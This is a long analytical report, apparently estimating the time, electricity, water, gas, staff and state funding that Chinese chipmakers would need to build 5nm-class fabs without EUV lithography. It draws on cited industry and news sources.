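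Other Chinese projects also took longer than McKinsey's 12 to 16 months, though their dates cover different stages. The chipmaker Hua Hong signed an agreement for a new fab in Wuxi in August 2017 (Yicai Global's *Shanghai Huahong Group to Build 12-Inch Integrated Circuit Production Lines in Wuxi*) and opened it 25 months later, on 17 September 2019 (China Daily's *Wuxi marks milestone for IC sector with $10b new plant*, 2019). CXMT allowed 22 months from the start of its project to the completion of the first fab building, and 27 months to build the second. McKinsey counts only the time to initial production, which a fab can begin with a few tools while builders are still working on the rest. For a whole phase at full output, two to two and a half years is a safer assumption, and a new 5nm-class process could take longer.

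### What money can speed up

A chipmaker can pay for more shifts, order tools before the building is ready, or build the shell years before it is needed. It can also start from an existing plant, which BCG estimates saves one to two years.

Micron bought a finished cleanroom in Tongluo and planned to begin refitting it in March 2026. It expects meaningful shipments only in its fiscal year 2028, which starts around September 2027 (StorageNewsletter), so the last stages take even an established manufacturer at least a year and a half.

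Qualification is the stage that extra money speeds up least. The fab can pay to run several experiments in parallel, but each round of results still takes a full production cycle, which is longer without EUV. Better analysis can shorten other parts of the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC says AI-assisted comparison of machine settings has cut the time it needs to validate new tools and reach high-volume manufacturing by more than 20%.

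A chipmaker can also spend more to build several phases at once, which raises total capacity sooner even if each phase takes as long as before. TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. A Chinese chipmaker that built the reference case's extra phase alongside the others would therefore lose little time in construction, if it could find the builders and tools.

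### The cleanroom shortage of 2026

Toolmakers could have shipped more equipment in 2026 if their customers had had more cleanroom space. Lam Research's Tim Archer told a Bernstein conference that the shortage remained a major constraint on shipments, while demand kept growing faster than expected (Barchart). He still expected the industry to sell about $140 billion or more of wafer-processing equipment that year.

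Cleanroom space is short because orders for tools can grow faster than fabs can be built. The trade association SEMI (2026) forecast that spending on tools for 300 mm fabs would rise 18% in 2026, to $133 billion, and a further 14% in 2027. A fab that breaks ground in response to this demand is ready about two years later. Finished space is valuable in the meantime, which helps explain why Micron bought another company's cleanroom while building its own.

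China does not seem to have the same problem, at least in advanced logic. SMIC's co-chief executive said the company was waiting for supporting equipment before it could use tools it had already bought, which suggests that floor space was not the obstacle. Dongzhou's appraisers also cited equipment as a source of uncertainty when choosing how to value SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. They noted that its dependence on imported equipment, and the effort to replace it with Chinese equipment, would affect future investment, but they did not mention a shortage of buildings.

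CXMT also planned to complete every building on its support site in the first stage of the project and install the equipment in stages. Chinese companies can do much of this work themselves, although some have hired foreign builders. HLMC, for example, hired Exyte.

This does not mean that China has large areas of finished cleanroom standing empty. Dongzhou found SMIC's Beijing subsidiary running close to full capacity on its 65nm to 28nm processes. SMIC agreed to build its Lingang fab in September 2021 (ijiwei's *China's largest chipmaker SMIC invests $8.87 billion*). The site was still growing in April 2026, when it received a permit for a 69,000 m² office extension to the first phase (Lingang Special Area Administration's *建设工程规划许可证* (2026)). The permit does not cover any cleanroom, so it does not show how much of the production floor is finished or in use.

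Archer expected Chinese equipment spending to be flat or slightly higher in 2026. This is weak evidence either way, because export controls limit what Lam can sell in China and he acknowledged that local suppliers had filled some of the gaps.

On balance, a Chinese chipmaker is more likely to wait for tools than for a building. It would still have to start the building about a year before the tools are due to arrive, and pay for it without knowing whether the tools will come.

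### Fabs that never opened

Several Chinese projects put up a building but never started production. The best known is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan (about $19 billion) on 14nm and 7nm chips. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and bought an immersion scanner from ASML. But it ran short of money and pledged the unused scanner to a bank as collateral for a loan. In July 2020, the district government warned that the project could stall for lack of funds. HSMC dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021 without having made a chip for sale.

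The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced a $10 billion fab in Chengdu in 2017 and closed the venture in 2020 before production began. The memory maker Fujian Jinhua got further and was installing tools in its new fab when the United States restricted exports to it in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the planned production stalled.

Companies elsewhere also stop building when their plans change. Tom's Hardware lists TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, as stalled after TSMC switched it from 7nm-class chips to more advanced ones.

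SMIC is more likely to finish its fabs than HSMC was, because it has working fabs, customers and experienced engineers. But it depends on foreign tools, as Jinhua did, and export controls could leave it with a finished building it cannot equip. The roughly 350,000 m² of cleanroom that its recent plans imply is therefore an upper limit on the space it will use, and a poor guide to its wafer output.

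## Electricity, water and gases for the extra steps

The fab in the reference case would draw roughly 270 MW of electricity on average with EUV, and about 45 MW more without it. At Chinese industrial prices, the extra electricity would cost about $36 million a year, which is less than 1% of the price of the extra tools. The increase is fairly small because the fab would no longer run EUV scanners, which draw far more power than any other tool. Water use would also rise, though probably not by enough to stop a project.

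### Where a fab's electricity goes

Gallagher (2025), in *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing*, attributes 40% to 50% of a fab's electricity use to everything other than the process tools. Her figures come from imec.netzero, a model in which imec adds up the electricity, water and materials used in every process step in a virtual fab.

Her colleague Rolin (2025) used the same model in *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* to break down the carbon emissions of a 28nm wafer. Some of the items' emissions come almost entirely from electricity use, so they roughly show how a fab divides its power.

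| Use | Emissions per wafer | Approximate share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Process tools | 225 kg | 49% |
| Chillers | 83 kg | 18% |
| Exhaust, compressed air, nitrogen, wastewater | 66 kg | 14% |
| Cleanroom air and other building services | 62 kg | 14% |
| Ultrapure water | 22 kg | 5% |

The chillers' share is somewhat too high, because their emissions include leaks of cooling fluid.

Nearly all the power a tool draws turns into heat, which the chillers and air handling must remove, so an extra etcher uses electricity both directly and through cooling. Etching and many deposition steps also need a vacuum, and the pumps on the floor below keep running between wafers. The power used for air handling depends mainly on floor area, so the extra 57,000 m² of cleanroom would use power even before any wafers were processed.

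The model covers tools, utilities and building services on the fab site. It leaves out the energy needed to make the equipment and construct the building. Rolin's comparison of chip generations assumes 60,000 wafers a month and tools that are busy 70% of the time. imec cautions that the model does not represent any specific manufacturer.

### One EUV exposure against the steps that replace it

Most process tools are rated at 5 to 50 kW, according to Rolin, while an EUV scanner can reach 1 MW. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives 5.5 kWh per wafer pass for the NXE:3800E, measured in 2025. At the rated 220 wafers an hour, that is about 1.2 MW.

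Imec estimated in a December 2020 article that an EUV scanner draws roughly ten times as much power as an immersion scanner. That suggests about 120 kW for an immersion scanner, or 0.4 kWh per exposure at 295 wafers an hour. Four immersion exposures would then use about 1.6 kWh, less than a third of what one EUV exposure uses. If immersion patterning uses more electricity overall, the extra must come from the etching, deposition and cleaning steps around the scanner.

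The 2020 study compared the energy used by two full sequences for the most demanding metal lines, one with a single EUV exposure and the other with SAQP. It calculated this by multiplying each tool's average power by the time a wafer spends in that tool. The result depends on the EUV scanner's speed, because the light source needs about the same power however many wafers pass through. imec found that the two sequences used equal energy when the scanner processed 110 wafers an hour.

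Edwards (2020), in *Chipmaking's new environment presented at IEDM*, reported slightly different figures from a keynote by imec's Sri Samavedam. EUV began to win at 100 wafers an hour, while at 40 an hour SAQP might use as little as half as much energy. These two points are enough for a rough estimate of both sequences. If the scanner draws 1.2 MW, an exposure takes 30.3 kWh at 40 wafers an hour and 12.1 kWh at 100. With x as the energy for the other steps in the EUV sequence,

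**30.3 + x = 2 × (12.1 + x), so x ≈ 6.1 kWh**

| EUV scanner speed | EUV exposure | Other steps | EUV total | SAQP total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 wafers an hour | 30.3 kWh | 6.1 kWh | 36.4 kWh | 18.2 kWh |
| 100 wafers an hour | 12.1 kWh | 6.1 kWh | 18.2 kWh | 18.2 kWh |
| 160 wafers an hour (NXE:3600D) | 7.6 kWh | 6.1 kWh | 13.7 kWh | 18.2 kWh |
| 220 wafers an hour (NXE:3800E) | 5.5 kWh | 6.1 kWh | 11.6 kWh | 18.2 kWh |

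SAQP therefore uses about 6.6 kWh more per layer than EUV patterning on a current scanner. At imec's other break-even speed of 110 wafers an hour, the gap would be 5.5 kWh. It would be wider if a 5nm-class layer needed more cut masks than imec assumed.

At the throughput implied by ASML's 2019 rule of thumb, immersion would have used less electricity than EUV. The rule was one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafer starts a month, or about 62 wafers an hour around the clock. A layer that needs a very high light dose could still slow a modern scanner enough to remove most of EUV's advantage.

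### Why imec's comparisons disagree

imec's estimates for whole wafers have changed direction over time. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models*, list figures from imec's 2020 conference paper. They give 1.52 kWh per square centimetre for a 7nm process without EUV and 2.15 kWh with it. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², so this is about 1,070 kWh per wafer against 1,520, or 41% more with EUV.

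In *The Environmental Footprint of Si Chip Manufacturing*, Rolin (2022) described two counteracting effects of EUV, which removes process steps but makes lithography use more electricity. An imec article (2025) later found that moving a 7nm process from immersion to EUV significantly lowers the energy used per wafer.

Faster scanners probably explain much of the change, but not all of it. Even at 40 wafers an hour, 12 EUV exposures would use about 360 kWh, less than the 450 kWh that the 2020 figures add for EUV. Those figures are also coarse, with the same value for single and double EUV patterning at 7nm and the same value for 5nm and 3nm.

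The 2025 result deserves more weight because it uses newer data and agrees with the break-even calculation. A fab without EUV probably uses more electricity per wafer today than one with EUV, although it would have used less in 2019.

### The load in the reference case

Applied Materials estimates that an EUV litho-etch loop uses 25 kWh of electricity and 15 litres of water per wafer, as reported by Patel and colleagues. The reference case adds 34 loops to each of 1.2 million wafers a year. At 25 kWh each, these loops would use 1.02 TWh a year, an average load of 116 MW.

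This is too high, since it charges every immersion exposure for an EUV scanner. At the 160 wafers an hour of 2023, the scanner accounts for about 7.6 of the 25 kWh. Replacing it with an immersion scanner leaves just under 18 kWh per loop. The net increase is then

**46 × 17.8 kWh − 12 × 25 kWh ≈ 520 kWh per wafer**

or 71 MW. Even this is probably an overestimate. At 25 kWh per loop, the 81 loops of the EUV process would take 2,025 kWh per wafer. The 2020 figures put a whole 5nm wafer at 2.75 kWh per square centimetre, or about 1,940 kWh, including all the steps that have nothing to do with patterning. As with its capital estimate, Applied Materials had reason to choose an expensive loop.

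Another estimate starts from the total electricity used per wafer. At 1,940 kWh each, 1.2 million wafers a year use 2.3 TWh, an average load of 266 MW. EUV accounts for about 10% of fab electricity, according to *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025). If patterning uses half of the other 90% and that use rises by 60%, as in the central cost estimate, it adds about 520 kWh per wafer. Removing EUV saves about 190 kWh, so the net increase is 330 kWh per wafer, or 45 MW across all wafers.

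| Method | Extra electricity per wafer | Per year | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, no credit for EUV | 850 kWh | 1.02 TWh | 116 MW |
| Applied Materials, immersion scanners, EUV credited | 520 kWh | 0.62 TWh | 71 MW |
| Half of non-EUV electricity, up 60% | 330 kWh | 0.40 TWh | 45 MW |
| imec's break-even speed, utilities added | 130–160 kWh | 0.16–0.19 TWh | 18–22 MW |

The last row is the 6.6 kWh gap multiplied by 12 layers, plus the energy for chillers and other services in the proportion Gallagher gives. This calculation treats every EUV layer like a dense metal line made with SAQP, although many are contacts and vias that need repeated litho-etch passes.

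The 190 kWh saving credited for EUV is the weakest part of the 45 MW estimate. At ASML's 5.5 kWh per pass, 12 exposures take only 66 kWh, about a third of that saving. Older scanners, idle time and cooling may account for the rest. If the saving were 66 kWh, the extra load would be about 63 MW, not far below the corrected Applied Materials figure.

The total for a 5nm wafer may also be too high. Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024), in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, give emissions for a more complex 3nm wafer that imply about 2,000 kWh. Gallagher's 2025 chart shows every generation below that, including several more advanced than 5nm. A lower total would reduce the load by the same proportion with or without EUV.

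Slow domestic tools could increase electricity demand more than the lack of EUV. If they required 20% more machines, and each drew as much power as a foreign one, the load would rise by about another 60 MW. The real increase would be smaller, because machines waiting for repair draw less power than running machines.

### What the power costs and whether the grid can supply it

At an assumed industrial price of 0.65 yuan (about 9 US cents) per kWh, the 0.4 TWh in the central estimate would cost $36 million a year, or $30 per wafer. Across the estimates in the table, the cost ranges from about $14 million to $92 million a year. Electricity for the whole fab, 2.7 TWh, would cost about $245 million a year.

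Electricity is a small part of the cost of running each pass. Applied Materials estimated that an EUV loop costs $70 per wafer. The loop uses 25 kWh, which costs a little over $2 at this electricity price. Doubling the power price would hardly affect the decision to build.

Electricity supply is unlikely to be the limit either. Shanghai uses about 200 TWh a year, Beijing 140 TWh and Guangdong 900 TWh. The complete fab would take about 1.4% of Shanghai's total, 2% of Beijing's or 0.3% of Guangdong's. The extra electricity needed because of the lack of EUV would be 0.3% or less of the total in all three.

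A fab puts more strain on its local grid connection than these shares suggest. It needs power day and night, and a brief interruption can ruin the wafers in its tools. TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment 'Budgets' of Chipmaking* (2025) advises chipmakers to plan substation upgrades, on-site storage and long-term supply contracts. It describes clusters of EUV scanners that, with their support systems, draw tens of megawatts. A fab without these scanners avoids that concentrated load but has a larger one spread across hundreds of tools.

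The complete fab would draw about 310 MW on average, so it would probably need several substations like the 110-kilovolt one at SMIC's Jingcheng site, or a higher-voltage connection. A larger connection could take longer than the roughly seven months SMIC needed, but the chipmaker can build it while the fab is under construction, which takes two years or more. The risk to the power supply is greatest in summer, when air conditioning raises demand across the city and the fab's chillers also run hardest.

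### Water

Fabs use ultrapure water to rinse wafers after cleaning and polishing, and ordinary water to replace what evaporates from cooling towers. Gallagher and colleagues found that water use rises with the number of process steps. Switching from EUV to immersion adds process steps, so it increases water use even where it saves scanner power.

Applied Materials' figure of 15 litres of water per loop gives a low estimate of 510 litres per wafer for the 34 extra loops, or about 0.6 million m³ a year. At that rate, all 81 loops in the EUV process use only about 1,200 litres per wafer. The figure may leave out the water used by cooling towers and the water lost during purification.

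A high estimate is 10,000 litres of water per wafer, since every generation of logic chip in Gallagher's chart takes less than that from the public supply. If the EUV process used that much and the total rose by 42%, the fab would need another 5 million m³ a year, or about 14,000 m³ a day. At an assumed $2 per cubic metre for supply, purification and treatment, the extra water would cost between $1 million and $10 million a year.

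Shanghai and Guangdong have large rivers, so water is unlikely to stop a project there. Beijing is drier and brings in much of its water from the south. The high estimate for the whole fab is 17 million m³ a year, about 0.4% of the roughly 4 billion m³ the city uses. That demand is probably manageable, but it could make a permit harder to get or require the fab to recycle more water.

In imec's tests, a single-step method for cleaning the back of the wafer used half as much water as the usual repeated cycle and was more than twice as fast. Cleaning steps rise by 67% in the reference case, so a fab without EUV would benefit more than most fabs.

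### Process gases and chemicals

Etching uses most of the fluorine-based greenhouse gases in chip production. Deposition tools use others, including nitrogen trifluoride, to clean their chambers. Part of the gas passes through unused, and a burner or plasma unit in the exhaust breaks it down. According to Rolin's 2025 presentation, these units can destroy 95% to 99% of it. Sulphur hexafluoride, one of the gases that escape, warms the climate about 25,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century.

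Multi-patterning adds most to these steps. Gallagher and colleagues put the direct emissions of a 3nm wafer at about 640 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent without exhaust treatment and about 130 kg with full treatment. If a 5nm-class wafer made with EUV emits the same amount, and its emissions rise by 81% in line with etching, the reference case adds about 620,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year without treatment and 125,000 with it. These estimates are high because some of the emissions come from other steps and from leaking coolant.

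By comparison, generating the extra 0.4 TWh would emit about 210,000 tonnes at the 2022 average for China's grid, which Zhang and colleagues give as 531 g per kWh. The extra electricity therefore does more damage to the climate than the extra gas if the exhaust is properly treated, but the gas does about three times as much if it is untreated.

More patterning passes would use more resist, developer and cleaning chemicals, but the fab would no longer need the hydrogen that EUV scanners consume.

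Saving gas can conflict with saving tool time. imec developed an etch that feeds gas in short pulses and, for one hard-mask step, cut the use of carbon tetrafluoride by 98%. But the step took longer, and the extra electricity and materials it used outweighed the gas saving. imec restored the speed by etching the thickest layer conventionally. A fab without EUV is likely to run short of etchers first, so it would lack the etcher time for the slower version even if that version had lower emissions.

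## Engineers and technicians for a longer process

The reference case needs about 4,800 staff with EUV, an estimate scaled from TSMC's Fab 18. Without EUV, the fab would need roughly 1,600 more, at a cost of about $90 million a year. China can probably find that many people, but engineers who have already run a 7nm-class line are much scarcer, and higher pay cannot produce more of them quickly.

### Which jobs grow with the extra passes

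Equipment technicians clean the tools, replace worn parts and find out why a tool has stopped. Process engineers set the gas flows, temperatures and times for each step. Integration engineers make the steps work as a sequence, and yield engineers trace faulty chips back to the step that caused the fault. Toolmakers also send their own engineers to install tools and make difficult repairs.

The number of technicians depends mainly on the number of tools. A fab runs day and night, so it must employ about five technicians to keep one on duty at all times, allowing for holidays and sick leave.

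Process and integration work grows with the number of steps, though not always in proportion. One engineer can look after several cut masks that use similar recipes. SAQP is harder, because the final position of each line depends on the width of the printed ridge, the thickness of two spacer films and several etches. If the lines are unevenly spaced, an engineer has to work out which of these went wrong.

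Wafer handling needs few extra people. BCG expects operating labour costs to stay fairly stable between fab generations, even as the number of steps rises, because leading-edge fabs are highly automated. It expects maintenance costs to rise because more complex tools need more skilled upkeep. But labour costs may stay stable partly because newer fabs can have better automation. Two fabs built in the same year have much the same automation, so the one with 42% more passes probably needs more staff.

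### Staff per wafer at Fab 18 and other foundries

TSMC's plan for the first three phases of Fab 18 works out to 48 employees per 1,000 wafer starts a month. The table compares this with other foundries (contract chipmakers). SMIC states its capacity in 200 mm wafers, and this was 1.059 million a month at the end of 2025, according to TrendForce. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this capacity equals about 471,000 of them a month.

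| | Employees | 300 mm wafers a month | Employees per 1,000 monthly wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, phases 1–3 | 4,000 | over 83,000 | 48 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, plan for two fabs | over 3,400 | over 100,000 | 34 |
| UMC, whole company | about 20,000 | about 400,000 | 50 |
| SMIC, whole company | 19,952 | 471,000 | 42 |
| SMIC, production staff only | 16,113 | 471,000 | 34 |

The ratios are surprisingly close, given that a 5nm wafer takes about twice as many passes as most wafers at SMIC or UMC. Some of the older fabs process 200 mm wafers with less automation, which offsets the labor saved by their simpler processes.

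The Fab 18 figure may be too low for a standalone fab. TSMC already had more than 10,000 employees in the same science park, so the new fab could borrow experienced people and share support departments. But if the three phases make the rumoured 150,000 wafers a month, the ratio is only 27.

SMIC needs more people for each patterning pass than Fab 18 does. If SMIC's wafers average 40 passes, an assumption close to the estimate for TSMC's 28nm-class fab, it has about 0.86 production employees for every 1,000 passes a month, compared with 0.59 at Fab 18. At SMIC's ratio, the reference case would need about 6,900 people even with EUV.

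### The extra staff and their wages

TSMC does not publish a breakdown of Fab 18's jobs by occupation, so the split below is an assumption. Technicians and equipment engineers increase by 35%, in line with the number of tools. Process, integration and yield engineers increase by 42%, in line with the mask count.

| Group | Staff with EUV | Increase | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment technicians and engineers | 1,900 | 35% | 670 |
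| Process engineers | 1,200 | 42% | 500 |
| Integration and yield engineers | 600 | 42% | 250 |
| Operators and shift managers | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Facilities, planning, IT and administration | 600 | 15% | 90 |
| **Total, rounded** | **4,800** | **33%** | **1,600** |

The estimate of 670 equipment staff is plausible. With five employees for each position, about 130 would be on duty at a time, or one for every six of the roughly 800 extra tools.

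The low estimate is 700 extra staff, if only the equipment group grows, and the high estimate is 2,900, if the fab starts from SMIC's 6,900 staff and every group grows by 42%. Slow domestic tools would raise any of these figures. If the fab needed 20% more machines to compensate, the central case would require about 500 more technicians.

The most recent pay figure comes from the recruitment company Liepin, quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Chip Talent Market Splits as Experience Trumps Degrees*. Chip jobs advertised in the first nine months of 2026 offered an average of 291,900 yuan a year, or about $44,000. The average includes well-paid design jobs, so it is probably higher than what technicians earn. Adding an assumed 30% for social insurance and other employer costs gives $57,000 per person.

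| | Extra staff | Cost per person | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | $57,000 | $40 million |
| Central | 1,600 | $57,000 | $91 million |
| High | 2,900 | $81,000 | $235 million |

The high case uses the average compensation of SMIC's research and development staff in 2025. The central figure adds about $76 to the cost of each wafer, more than twice what the extra electricity adds. This is still small compared with the cost of the extra tools, which would be about $800 million a year if the fab spread their $4 billion price over five years.

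### How large the Chinese shortage is

The most widely quoted figure for China's shortage of chip workers is 300,000. Yicai's Chinese edition repeated it in October 2026, citing a training alliance in Shanghai that had taken it from an industry white paper in May 2024. Che, in the South China Morning Post, reported an older Peking University estimate that the shortage had doubled from 150,000 in 2015 to about 300,000 in 2019.

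Other estimates are lower. The research firm CCID Consulting forecast a shortage of 220,000 people, according to China Daily's *Semiconductor industry to overcome challenges*. TelecomLead's *China boosts efforts to train semiconductor engineers* cites an estimate of 200,000 from a white paper by a CCID institute and the national industry association. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese news and research company, estimated a shortage of only 35,000 for 2022, based on its figures of 199,300 people needed and 164,300 available.

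These figures cannot all measure the same thing. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* cites a forecast that the industry would need 789,000 people by 2024, about four times DIGITIMES's figure for demand two years earlier, so the two almost certainly define the industry differently. Shortages of this kind are also forecasts, not counts of vacancies. Huxiu's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026) makes the same point about an American estimate of a 67,000-person shortage by 2030, which comes from a 2023 model that assumed existing graduation rates would continue.

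The American estimate shows that a shortage can affect several occupations at once, with technicians making up 39% of it, engineers 41% and computing staff 20%. Huxiu attributes the lack of technicians to shift work, poor local services and unclear career paths, even though the pay is decent. Colleges can train technicians fairly quickly if they can afford the equipment, but more than 60% of the missing engineers need a master's degree or a doctorate.

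The 1,600 extra staff in the reference case would be about 0.5% of the largest Chinese estimate and 5% of the smallest. But adding 500,000 wafers of monthly capacity, the target that Nikkei reported for 2030, would take five fabs with 6,400 staff each. The total of 32,000 is more than one and a half times as many people as SMIC employs now.

### Many graduates, few experienced engineers

Chinese universities already produce plenty of graduates in relevant subjects. There were about 210,000 in 2020, according to an industry white paper, but only about 14% of them, or 29,000, went to work in chips. Enrolment has since risen, and DIGITIMES's *China's AI talent demand spreads into chips, rare earths, and new materials* (2026) reports that graduates are moving towards semiconductors and manufacturing as pay in those fields overtakes pay in software.

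Many new engineers now struggle to find a first job. An engineer needs three to five years of project experience to become fully capable, according to Wang Pan, a chip company founder quoted by Yicai Global. About 62% of the jobs in Liepin's data require three to ten years of experience. Most of the Yicai Global article concerns chip design, but the shortage extends to the people who run machines. Advertisements for semiconductor equipment engineers rose 83% in a year, the second-fastest growth of any chip occupation, according to Yicai's Chinese edition.

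DIGITIMES saw the same division in 2023, when the supply of designers was approaching demand but wafer manufacturing was still short of people. A new fab could therefore recruit most of its junior staff from universities, but would have to hire many of its senior staff from other fabs.

Chinese chip companies are granting shares to keep their staff. *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (Stan, 2026) reports that AMEC has granted shares to more than 97% of its employees and the AI chip designer Cambricon to 85%. SMIC's broadest share scheme covers about 23% of its staff. An executive at the foundry Chongqing Xinlian said that keeping skilled people was one of the main limits on faster expansion (Tom's Hardware). When one Chinese fab hires an engineer away from another, the country gains no experience, although the engineer may be more useful in the new fab.

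China has also recruited abroad. Its 2014 chip policy called for bringing in foreign technical and management teams, partly through the Thousand Talents programme, according to Glenn Tiffert of the Hoover Institution. SMIC's co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song worked at TSMC and Samsung before joining in 2017.

Taiwan and South Korea have since made such recruitment harder. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of hiring engineers illegally, and accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as cover. In 2023, South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing plans in order to build a copy of Samsung's Xi'an memory fab. He denied the charge. These cases do not show how many engineers still move, but a chipmaker that needs several thousand staff could rely on such recruitment for only a small number of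 specialists.

### American staff and foreign service engineers

Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at fabs in China. The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone working in the United States. A later amendment exempted people who work for companies from the United States and many allied countries, but not those who work for Chinese companies.

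Many executives who built up China's chip industry had studied and worked in the United States and held American passports, according to the South China Morning Post, so the rule put them in a difficult position. One was Gerald Yin, the founder of AMEC, which has since listed him as a Chinese national. Executives can change nationality and stay, so the rule probably removed fewer leaders than the number who held American passports.

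Losing toolmakers' service staff affects daily production more directly. After the rule came in, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the memory maker YMTC, as they had from Fujian Jinhua in 2018. BCG says most chipmakers need experienced technicians on site, from either the toolmaker or another contractor. If each technician looked after ten tools, the reference case without EUV would need about 300 of them in addition to the 6,400 employees.

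A chipmaker can train its own people to do the work or hire former employees of the toolmakers. Repairs will still take longer at first, particularly if a fault requires software or parts that only the toolmaker has. If availability fell from 90% to 85%, the fab would need 5.9% more tools for the same output. If this happened to all $20 billion of tools in the reference case without EUV, the additional tools would cost about $1.2 billion, as much as 13 years of the extra wages.

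SMIC put N+3 into production with restricted support after the 2022 rule, so the loss of American staff did not stop it from developing a more difficult process. The loss may have slowed the work and made the machines less productive, but SMIC publishes neither development times nor tool availability.

### Whether know-how spreads fast enough

A chipmaker can copy a working process to a new site instead of developing it again. Intel became known for a method called Copy Exactly, in which a new fab duplicates the tools, recipes and even the pipe layouts of the original. Engineers at the new site can then compare each result with a known good one.

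SMIC appears to be doing something similar. Three people told Nikkei (in KrASIA) that Liang was SMIC's top technical adviser in reproducing the Shanghai 7nm-class process at its Beijing plants. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC and its parent group Hua Hong, at the government's direction rather than by choice. Nikkei reports that Huawei is also giving Hua Hong technical support, and that at least one other Huawei-linked company in southern China aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm.

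A licence from SMIC can transfer recipes, design rules and mask data, but not the judgement of an engineer who has seen a spacer film fail, unless SMIC also sends people. SMIC has little commercial reason to send its best engineers to a competitor.

Different tools also make it harder to copy a process from one fab to another. A recipe written for a foreign etcher may give a different line width on a Chinese one, so engineers have to adjust that step and often the steps before and after it. Each new fab that uses more domestic equipment than the last can therefore copy less. A fab without EUV has more steps to adjust.

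The number of experienced people sets a rough limit on growth. Suppose every employee on SMIC's existing advanced lines is experienced, and a new fab can work if a quarter of its staff are. SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025 was 45,000 wafers a month, so spreading those people across more fabs could support

**45,000 ÷ 0.25 = 180,000 wafers a month**

That is enough for China's first goal of 100,000 wafers, but far short of its goal of 600,000 in 2030. If half the staff had to be experienced, the limit would be 90,000. Starting from Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers, the limit would be below 80,000 even if only a quarter of the staff had to be experienced.

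New recruits raise the limit only after several years. By Wang's estimate, an engineer hired at the end of 2026 would be fully capable between late 2029 and late 2031. SMIC's research and development staff, who would be the natural choice to help transfer a process, grew by only 3% in 2025, to 2,403, while the company's total capacity grew by about 12%. About two in five of these staff are under 30.

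Know-how is therefore probably spreading fast enough for the next one or two fabs, but not for the five or six that the 2030 target requires. Even in the next fabs, a copied process may not yield as many good chips as the original. One of Nikkei's sources said the main bottleneck was still the quality and quantity of SMIC's output.

Inexperience could cost far more than the extra salaries. If 60% of the original fab's chips worked and only 50% of the copy's did, the copy would have to start 120,000 wafers a month to match the original's output from 100,000. The extra 20,000 wafers a month would require more tools, more floor space and about 1,300 more staff.

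## Central and local government money for Chinese fabs

Big Fund III, the Chinese government's largest chip fund, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $51 billion at the mid-2026 rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar. Little of that money has visibly reached fabs. The fund's shareholders may take up to ten years to pay in the capital, and its deals with published prices total only about 5 billion yuan. Most of the money for a new Chinese fab comes from the chipmaker, its city and the banks. SMIC alone planned to spend about $8.1 billion on plant and equipment in 2026.

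### Who owns Big Fund III

The fund is the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) reports that it was incorporated on 24 May 2024 with a 15-year term. The table combines shareholdings from heise's *Big Fund III* and the Taipei Times.

| Shareholder | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
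| Ministry of Finance | 17.4% | 60bn yuan |
| China Development Bank Capital | 10.5% | 36bn yuan |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group, owned by the city | 8.7% | 30bn yuan |
| Five large state banks | about 6% each | about 105bn yuan |
| Eleven others | about 33% | about 113bn yuan |

The others include investment firms owned by the Beijing and Shenzhen governments.

The ministry's 60 billion yuan is more likely to be registered capital, which shareholders have promised, than paid-in capital, which they have handed over. The Taipei Times calls it paid-in capital, but it is the ministry's entire share, and the newspaper reported it within days of the fund's registration. The state banks told their shareholders in May 2024 that they expected to pay in full within ten years. If every investor paid evenly over that period, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan ($5 billion) a year, less than SMIC's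 annual capital spending.

Phase I started in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan and phase II in 2019 with 204 billion, so phase III is about as large as the two together. Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending* puts investment at about $100 billion in the first phase and $41 billion in the second, although their registered capital comes to only about $20 billion and $30 billion. The higher totals may include what other investors put into the same projects. The $100 billion figure could also be a mistake for yuan, since Gao says the fund began with roughly 100 billion yuan to invest.

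### Shares instead of grants

Big Fund III buys shares in companies. By comparison, the American CHIPS Act of 2022 included $39 billion in grants, which chipmakers don't have to repay, and $75 billion in loans and guarantees. A company that sells shares to Big Fund III pays no interest on the money and has no repayment date, which suits a fab that takes years to earn anything. The fund owns part of the business and expects to sell its stake before its term ends in 2039.

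Government equity can cost a successful chipmaker more than a loan. SMIC owns many of its fabs jointly with national and city funds. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's partners were entitled to $223 million of its $651 million profit, or 34%, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC's finance costs for the first half of the year were lower, at $179 million. But if a fab loses money, its partners bear part of the loss, whereas interest on a bank loan would still be due.

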